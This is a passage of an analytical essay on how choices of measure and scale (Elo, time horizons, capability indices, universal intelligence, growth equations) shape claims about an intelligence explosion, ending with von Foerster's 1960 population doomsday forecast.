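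Claims about growth are the most sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every ten decisions, and its engineers double the number of decisions per mistake each year.

| Year | Decisions per mistake | Doublings so far | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 3 | 98.75 |
| 4 | 160 | 4 | 99.375 |

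Measured in decisions per mistake, the machine's progress is accelerating, with yearly gains of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Measured in doublings, its progress is steady. Measured by the percentage correct, its progress is slowing, with gains of 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. All three columns show the same machine, with the five years in the same order. Knowing only that order therefore isn't enough to tell whether the machine's progress accelerated.

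Yudkowsky notes that exponential increases in computing power let an unchanged chess program search the tree of possible moves only linearly deeper, which seems to yield linear gains in Elo rating. Elo is an interval scale, on which a fixed gap between two players means a fixed chance of winning. A critic can say that each further gain of 100 points requires a multiple of the computing power needed for the last one, which looks like stagnation. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one, so an advocate who reports odds instead of ratings can say that the same program improves exponentially.

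### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers uses three levels in his argument for an intelligence explosion. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He stipulates that only behaviour counts, so a critic who thinks machines can never truly understand anything may still accept that one of them is AI+. He also keeps the human baseline at today's level and classes people with brain implants as artificial. He does not count speed alone as intelligence, so a copy of an average mathematician that ran a thousand times faster would still be only AI, even if it proved more theorems than anyone alive.

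The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and complained, in a post on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. He added that telling them apart would require a quantitative measure of intelligence, which nobody has.

Pigliucci's criticism is half right when applied to the published paper. The paper does define the three levels, but each definition contains the word "intelligent", and Chalmers assumes for the time being that some measure can assign a value to every system. Pigliucci also asks for more than AI and AI+ require, because a ranking is enough to separate them, just as a chess club can tell that a newcomer beats all its members without measuring anyone's talent. His criticism is strongest against AI++, which depends on the size of a gap in intelligence.

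Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The argument requires each generation of machines to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. Suppose successive generations score 100, 110, 120 and 130. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2.000, 2.041, 2.079 and 2.114, and the steps shrink from 0.041 to 0.038 to 0.035. If the original scores keep rising by 10, the logarithmic steps eventually fall below any fixed minimum.

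Drew McDermott objects that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers answers that his definitions set a minimum size for each step, so the objection does not affect his formal argument. He is right, but the minimum holds only on the scale he uses to define it. McDermott could accept every fact about the machines and still describe their steps as shrinking on a different scale, and the two would then be arguing about units.

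Chalmers repairs the argument by treating each step as a ratio and requiring AI++ to have some fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". He also restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But there is still no procedure for finding out whether one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another.

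Hanson had pointed out that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, so people might reach superintelligence without any machines. In the same reply, Chalmers answers that this gives 90 points in 300 years, which he counts as AI+ at best. That seems a fair judgement, but IQ cannot confirm it, because Chalmers defines superintelligence by comparison with the gap between humans and mice, and IQ tests cannot measure that gap.

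### Doing without intelligence

Chalmers restates the argument for people who deny that intelligence is a single thing or that it can be compared between humans and machines. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating further systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

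He makes this precise by giving every system a positive number for G. He then defines a second number, G′, as the highest G that the system can build into another system. The argument needs two assumptions about them:

- Humans can build a system with more G than they have themselves.
- Among the systems that follow, one with *k* times the G of another has at least *k* times its G′.

If the first machine has twice our G, the next has at least four times our G, and a hundredfold increase takes seven generations. Chalmers needs to assume only that, for every level of H, some level of G is enough to produce it.

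Pigliucci dismissed this version too, because Chalmers left both G and its link to other capacities unspecified. He was right that it is a template, but that makes it useful for a neutral definition. A critic can accept its form and still deny that any real capacity fits it, without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

The restatement still depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers says that a number measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, and adds that one might also want degrees of the number to match degrees of the capacity. His proof depends on ratios, so it needs this further condition. If four generations of programs score 10, 12, 14 and 16 for programming ability, the ratio between successive scores falls (1.20, 1.17, 1.14), and the second assumption fails. Replacing each score *s* with 2 to the power *s* gives 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. The ratio is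 then always 4, and the assumption holds. Both sets of scores give the same ranking, so to choose between them somebody has to say what four times the programming ability means, perhaps finishing the same job in a quarter of the time.

Chalmers is more worried about the link between G and H. He says that people care about the singularity because they care about particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace or being happy, and that many of these do not amplify themselves. They will explode only if they correlate with a capacity that does amplify itself, and abilities that rise together in humans may not do so in machines. He partly answers this worry by noting that G need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. For example, a system that is better at design might be better at creating happy systems, even if it is not obviously happier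 itself.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the missing measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To turn this into mathematics, they treat an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, and an environment as anything that sends those observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

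The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on making decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

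The formula gives some sensible results. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one complicated environment and fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats those actions, scores higher. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

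Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, and no one can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument against putting a particular exam into a definition of intelligence, but a forecast about intelligence still needs some observation to settle it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test, a task they called "not straightforward".

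A more damaging problem is that program length depends on the programming language, or strictly on the reference machine that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected little effect among highly intelligent ones if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It used a reference machine that gives great weight to one peculiar environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a certain fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With choices like this, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy, even pressing the same button for ever, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented,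 is "entirely subjective". Their example is contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to pick out the natural machines.

Even with a fixed machine, the weights favour simple environments. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in the rest almost completely determines an agent's score. The environments in which advocates expect a superintelligence to excel, such as a national economy, presumably take more than 100 bits, so performance in them hardly affects the score.

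No agent can score above 1 on Legg and Hutter's scale, because no total reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. If a human scored 0.2, nothing could be more than five times as intelligent, and any long series of improvements would have to flatten out. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a human would score, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might compare well. Machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than people" may therefore be mathematically impossible on this scale.

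### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the search for a single absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill results from intelligence but is a poor measure of it, because developers can make a system skilled at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a given range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

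Chollet measures the difficulty of generalising with program lengths. He takes the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly and asks how much more code is needed to make it handle the test. He then divides that amount by the length of the shortest program that handles the test. If that program is 1,000 bits long and 300 of those bits must be added to the training program, the difficulty is 0.3. If the training program already handles the test, the difficulty is zero and the task does not show any ability to generalise. Chollet thus relies on the same kind of shortest program that makes universal intelligence impossible to calculate.

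Chollet also insists that human intelligence is specialised. He compares it with physical fitness, where people who run well tend also to swim well, but the fittest athlete would not survive on the surface of Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore ties every measurement to a range of tasks and a value for each task, and he calls the choice of range "entirely subjective". Leike and Hutter used the same words, but Chollet means that measuring anything requires such a choice. Daniel Dennett was more pessimistic and concluded that any measure humans devise will distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, which is all that a forecast of their future requires.

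Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. They think limits on computing resources are unnecessary in the definition, or even wrong, because a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Chollet is concerned mainly with efficient use of knowledge and experience, and Legg and Hutter note that their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data.

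Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the moves it takes to solve each one. The designers made what they call an "opinionated decision" to let this single number stand for data, time, computing and risk. An AI beats the test when it needs no more moves than people do, on average, in environments it has never seen. Moves have a true zero, so ratios make sense. Each game also has a minimum number of moves, so if people solve one in 20 and the shortest solution takes 10, no intellect can be more than twice as efficient as people.

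*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. It adds that a system can outperform educated adults on tasks that require knowledge and still score near the minimum on these tests.

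That last remark dates from June 2026, and the scores have changed considerably since. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard surrounding software and 99.9 per cent, on the same day, with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Anyone reporting an AI's score therefore has to specify which software counts as part of the AI. Cost matters too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand, so comparing them by accuracy alone hides a large difference.

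### A metric that measures its makers

A formula can produce a number even when nobody has measured its inputs. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offer what they call the first objective metric of how near the singularity is. They list nine capacities, including creativity and reasoning, and seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess. They assign probabilities to these themselves, combine them with Bayes' theorem, average the nine results and get 83 per cent.

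Two of the capacities, including the initiative to find interesting problems, were set at 50 per cent because there was no evidence about them. Setting each at 10 per cent would lower the final figure from 83 per cent to 75. The averaging is also hard to defend. If a general AI needs all nine capacities and they are independent, the percentages should be multiplied, which gives about 14 per cent.

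### Defining by pointing

Yudkowsky suggests postponing the definition of intelligence. He imagines early scientists who ask why fire is hot. If somebody asks what they mean by "fire", they shouldn't answer "the release of phlogiston", because that is a theory of fire, and one that turned out to be false. They should point to the bright hot stuff coming out of the burning sticks. He likewise points to intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

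Yudkowsky's own theory is that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steers a chessboard towards positions it has won. The term "cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees and beavers, because a human engineer can study both the hive and the dam and then design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also produces designs in many domains, but it is less efficient than human engineers because it needs far more time and computation. Yudkowsky treats this definition as part of his answer but says it may not suit the question, because it does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe.

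Pointing to the phenomenon in question keeps a definition from settling the debate in advance. Yudkowsky criticises one writer who defines self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program. Under that definition, improvement can grow no faster than the logarithm of time, which seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky objects that a machine might invent powerful technologies without improving in this sense at all.

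Yudkowsky introduces the word "intelligence" by pointing at examples, which is probably the most neutral way to do it, since an advocate and a critic can both look at them. He goes on to ask what a machine could do if it had intelligence "in large quantities", but the examples don't provide a scale for measuring how much a machine has.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 on two scales

Two measures in current use show how much depends on the choice of quantity and scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced one, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. METR first times people on the tasks. It then runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as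 Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase, or almost six doublings in 29 months. In March 2026 METR published a correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent and GPT-4's stayed the same, the increase would still be 49-fold.

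The research organisation Epoch AI scores the same two models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the whole table of scores. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

GPT-5 scores 24.2 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. The equivalent percentage increase, 19 per cent, is meaningless because the zero of the index is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the order of the models and the gaps between them would stay the same, but the increase would be 94 per cent. If it added 100, the increase would be 11 per cent. Only the gap in points is meaningful, and readers can compare it with other gaps. The index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 a year from then until September 2026,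 when GPT-6 Astra reached 167.

A 61-fold rise in the horizon and a 24-point rise in the index describe the same advance. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points on the index over this period, so the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon. An advocate who wants to show an explosion will cite the horizon in minutes, and a critic who wants to show steady progress will cite the index.

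Minutes form a ratio scale, so one task can be 61 times as long as another, but that does not make GPT-5 61 times as intelligent as GPT-4. Adding up two hundred numbers takes a person twice as long as adding up one hundred but requires no more intelligence. The tasks also come from software engineering and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. A model at its 50 per cent horizon also fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

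Time horizons are also hard to measure when a model solves most of the longest tasks available, because the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The newest models are reaching this limit. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a value of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

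METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra. At four index points per doubling of the horizon, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would translate into a horizon of more than 60 hours, but nobody can test that figure until somebody writes and times enough tasks of that length. At present neither measure can show that Astra is any particular number of times as capable as GPT-5, because the index has no true zero and the time horizon, which has one, does not cover the strongest models.

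## Specifying accelerating growth

Even when both sides agree on a quantity and a ratio scale, "accelerating" can refer to absolute or percentage growth. Absolute growth is the amount added each year, and percentage growth is that amount as a share of what was already there. In Thorstad's example, a rise from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same absolute growth as a rise from 2 to 3, but the same percentage growth as a rise from 2 to 4.

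Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Savings of £1,000 at 5 per cent interest earn £50 in the first year and £52.50 in the second, so they accelerate in the absolute sense but not in the percentage sense. Even an economy that grows by 2 per cent every year accelerates in the absolute sense, and few critics of the singularity would deny a forecast of such growth.

Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. He thinks this is why most writers on the intelligence explosion assume faster than exponential growth. The twenty-year figure supports that only weakly. If machines became a thousand times more intelligent by the late 2040s, few people would say the change had been too slow to count, even if the percentage rate had never risen. Speed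 and acceleration are separate properties, so a definition has to specify which it requires.

### The growth equation

Sandberg uses a simple equation for knowledge that helps people to produce more knowledge:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge and X′ is the amount that researchers add to it per year. If existing knowledge doesn't help them, X′ is constant. If knowing twice as much lets them work twice as fast, X′ is proportional to X, and if it lets them work four times as fast, X′ is proportional to X². The exponent φ is 0 in the first case, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, and g scales X′.

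Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1). There are three regimes:

- If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as X grows. The absolute amount added each year still rises as long as φ is above 0.
- If φ is exactly 1, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential.
- If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises with X. Growth is hyperbolic, and X reaches infinity at a finite date.

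To find that date, collect the terms in X on one side and integrate. If X₀ is the starting value, this gives

X^(1−φ) = X₀^(1−φ) − (φ−1)gt

When φ is above 1, the left side is 1 divided by a positive power of X, so it can reach zero only if X is infinite. The right side reaches zero when

t = 1 / ((φ−1) × g × X₀^(φ−1))

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same result for AI that designs AI.

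Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.1 per year. X reaches infinity after 1/0.1 = 10 years if φ = 2, and after 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 years if φ = 1.1. If φ = 1, X never reaches infinity.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 | Infinity |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
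| 90 | 30.25 | 8,103 | 10 billion | – |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | Infinity | – |

After ten years the curve for φ = 1.1 is only about 5 per cent above the exponential one, although only the φ = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in finite time. Measurements of technology are rarely accurate enough to distinguish the two. Two people could therefore agree on a decade of data and still disagree about whether the growth was hyperbolic, so hyperbolic growth is a poor basis for a definition.

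The expression g × X₀^(φ−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, so the time left until X becomes infinite is 1/((φ−1) × the current rate). Kendiukhov's example uses processor performance as a proxy for machine intelligence and assumes that it doubles every 18 months, a continuous rate of 46 per cent a year. He supposes that people are 100 times as intelligent as the machines, so human engineers need about ten years to close the gap. The machines then take over the engineering with φ = 2, and their intelligence becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. With φ = 1.1 and the same rate at the handover, this last stage would take almost 22 years. Kendiukhov calls his calculation an illustration and concedes that we cannot tell from the present trend how growth will depend on the engineer's intelligence once machines take over.

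### Shrinking doubling times

Hyperbolic growth is easier to picture as a series of doublings. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. Their total, S, is 4 years, because halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2. The growth equation produces these doublings when φ = 2 and g = 0.25. Starting from 1, X reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. It passes 1,000 about a day and a half before the four years end.

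The total is finite because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If that fraction were nine-tenths instead of a half, the total would be 20 years. But doubling times can also shrink forever without adding up to a finite total. Suppose the first doubling takes 2 years, the second 2/2, the third 2/3, the fourth 2/4 and so on. The sum of this series grows without limit, so X never reaches infinity. Even so, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold rise, take less than six years, and the first hundred take a little over ten.

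This is approximately double exponential growth, in which the logarithm of X grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate rises, but it has no finite-time singularity. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil arguing for something similar, on the grounds that the value of a network with n users grows as n times the logarithm of n. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because he thought infinite information very unlikely.

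A small change to an equation can turn one kind of growth into the other. Sandberg reports a result by the roboticist Hans Moravec that growth is double exponential if X′ = (1 + log X)X, but that X reaches infinity in a finite time if the logarithm is squared. Sandberg also doubts Kurzweil's assumption that computing resources grow exponentially whatever happens to knowledge. If new knowledge also increased those resources, for instance by making the economy richer, Kurzweil's equations would produce a finite-time singularity after all.

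A definition can avoid this dispute by requiring only that each doubling take less time than the last, but even that may be too strict. Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential phases, for hunting, farming and industry, which had doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. In his account, the percentage growth rate stays roughly constant within each phase and jumps more than a hundredfold from one phase to the next. Someone who expects another such jump expects acceleration, even though most doublings in this history took about as long as the ones before them.

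### Bostrom's 18 months

In a hyperbolic growth model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. These figures fit the growth equation with φ at about 1.8. By Bostrom's definitions, this would be a "moderate" takeoff, which lasts months or years, rather than a "fast" one, which lasts minutes, hours or days.

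Bostrom explains the rate of growth as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort spent improving the machine, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does all its own design work, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, X. With constant recalcitrance, X′ is then proportional to X, and growth is only exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires each new unit to be easier to add than the last.

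If recalcitrance is constant, each unit of improvement takes the same effort, so each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 requires one unit of improvement, while going from 100 to 200 requires a hundred. Anyone who says that progress is becoming harder therefore has to specify whether they mean harder per unit or harder per doubling.

### The returns threshold

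AI research could therefore be self-reinforcing even if good ideas became harder to find, as Thorstad argues they nearly always do. Whether it would be depends on how quickly the difficulty rises compared with the research capacity each advance adds.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, that doubling their capability is as good as doubling the number of researchers, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Twice the workforce can do 1.5 times the work in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the doublings take 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … years, which adds up to four years. If the work grew by a factor of 2.5 instead, each doubling would take a quarter longer than the last, and progress would slow down. At the threshold, a factor of 2, every doubling takes the same time and φ is 1.

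The history of computer chips allows a rough estimate. Thorstad cites a 2020 economic review, which found that chip-makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 through huge increases in labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over the period, while an eighteenfold rise in effort is about four doublings. Transistor numbers thus doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so each doubling of transistor numbers took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before.

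If chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had done the work of twice as many researchers, progress would have been far above the threshold. Thorstad presents the same eighteenfold fall as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The fall does show diminishing returns, but under those assumptions returns would not have diminished fast enough to prevent an explosion.

The estimate is very uncertain as a guide to AI. The assumption that twice the transistors are worth twice the researchers is generous. According to a survey that Thorstad cites, weather prediction, like chess, has improved only linearly with exponential increases in computing power. If matching the effect of twice the researchers took more than about five doublings of transistor numbers, a 36-fold increase, the process would fall below the threshold. Chip research also requires factories and energy,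 which extra researchers would not supply. Returns in software may be quite different, and AI systems could probably change software more quickly than hardware.

Returns vary between fields. Thorstad reports that spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. The productivity of this research therefore roughly halved. Given this fall, yields would have had to nearly double over the same period for returns to be above the threshold.

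A neutral definition leaves out causes, so it does not need the threshold. The threshold matters when people argue about whether to expect the acceleration, and both sides then need to state what they are doubling and what counts as effort.

### Infinity as the limit of a model

Kendiukhov defines a "strong singularity" as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. He prefers this to a "weak" singularity, in which machines merely exceed human intelligence, because a machine of infinite intelligence would have passed every threshold anyone might propose. This removes the ambiguity about which threshold counts, but he accepts that AI cannot actually reach an infinite level, so by his own account the strong singularity can only be an approximation to something else.

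Sandberg describes economists who instead exclude φ above 1 from their models. They require that knowledge never become infinite, which rules out φ above 1, and that it not have started from zero at a definite date in the past, which rules out φ below 1. That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that an abstract model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists treat them as the limit of the theory without giving up the rest of it.

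A critic who argues that nothing can be infinite has shown only that the equation fails at some value of X. In the example with φ = 2, X reaches 10 after nine years and 1,000 less than four days before the tenth year ends. The forecaster would be right about an enormous change if the equation held until X was 1,000, but wrong about nearly all of that change if it stopped holding when X was 3. A forecast based on such an equation should therefore include the highest value of X at which its author still trusts the equation.

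The date of infinity can still be useful as a latest date by which something must change. The physicists Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, interpret it as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. But the date can be very sensitive to the inputs. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model of what happens once machines can do a computer scientist's job. Spending adds machines to the research community, and a larger community makes the price of computing power fall faster. In Sandberg's version, computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years. If a year's spending, at the starting price, adds as much research capacity as the whole community had at the start, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth more than twenty-one.

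### Logistic growth and how long the growth must last

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, called logistic. Sandberg writes it as

X′ = r(K − X)X

where K is the ceiling and r is a constant. While X is small, K − X hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. X grows fastest, in absolute terms, when it is half of K, and then approaches K more and more slowly. Knowledge might behave like this if there were only so many useful facts to discover and the remaining ones became harder and harder to find.

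With a ceiling of 1,000, a starting value of 1 and an early growth rate of 10 per cent a year, X reaches 19.7 after thirty years, compared with 20.1 for an exponential curve with no ceiling. After a hundred years it reaches 957, compared with 22,026. Thirty years of data would hardly reveal the ceiling, so a forecaster who extended the exponential curve could be badly wrong. But X still grows almost a thousandfold. Pointing out that growth will level off does not refute a forecast of a thousandfold rise unless the ceiling is too low to allow it.

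Some physical limits are very high. Sandberg mentions that a one-kilogram system a metre in radius can hold at most about 10^43 bits of information. A terabyte is about 10^13 bits, so one terabyte of storage could double about a hundred times before reaching that limit. Other limits, such as the supply of energy or money, may be much closer.

Thorstad argues that the growth must continue until it produces the break in history, and that a high rate today is no evidence that it will. Two advocates he cites, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, or seven to ten doublings. A definition should therefore state the starting level, the multiple X must reach and the time allowed. A quantity that doubled three times at a rising rate and then stopped would have accelerated but fallen short of a forecast of ten doublings.

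### The forecast for 13 November 2026

A 1960 forecast of human population included nearly all of these details. Heinz von Foerster, an expert on cybernetics, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". By their formula, the number of people would become infinite on that date.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his students thought that people might be an exception, since they can communicate and cooperate against nature. A larger population might then raise its own growth rate. They assumed that the percentage growth rate was proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. That is the growth equation with φ = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is

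N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the three constants that fitted them best:

- t₀, the date of infinity, was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.
- K was 179 billion, give or take 14 billion.
- k was 0.990, give or take 0.009.

Because k is so close to 1, φ is almost exactly 2, and the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for two thousand years of rough estimates. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed that growth takes this form because more people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people. Sandberg reports that Kremer found historical growth rates to be proportional to population, as this explanation predicts.

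The exact day was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The estimate's margin of 5.5 years was too wide to justify naming an exact day.

The table compares the formula with later figures. Thorstad gives the populations for 1900 and 1975. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* quotes the United Nations figure of 8.2 billion for 2024, and the last figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

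| Date | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| Start of 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |
| October 2026 | 1.9 trillion | 8.3 billion |

The formula gives a population of about 60 trillion on 12 November 2026, with roughly two square metres of land per person, and an infinite population the next day. The prediction failed, as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) confirms. Both UA.News and HeadTopics describe the model as exponential, but an exponential curve fitted to the same data would stay finite at every date.

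The forecast did well for about thirty years. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recalls that critics wrote to *Science* to call it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". They were right that the population could not become infinite. But the economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay Nautilus summarises, found that in the 1960s and 1970s the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

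Writers disagree about when world population stopped following the hyperbolic formula. SciTechDaily puts it at around 1993, halfway to doomsday. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, shows population still ahead of the formula in 1994, while Sandberg says the hyperbolic fit had failed since 1970. The dates may differ partly because the totals and the growth rate departed from the formula at different times. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by UA.News, dates the peak in the percentage growth rate to the early 1960s. The formula requires that rate to rise every year, so its main assumption began to fail soon after publication. The totals took decades to show this because population was ahead of the formula and first had to fall back to it. A forecaster who tracks the growth rate as well as the total can notice such an error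 much sooner, though it still takes some years to tell whether the rate has peaked or only paused in its rise.

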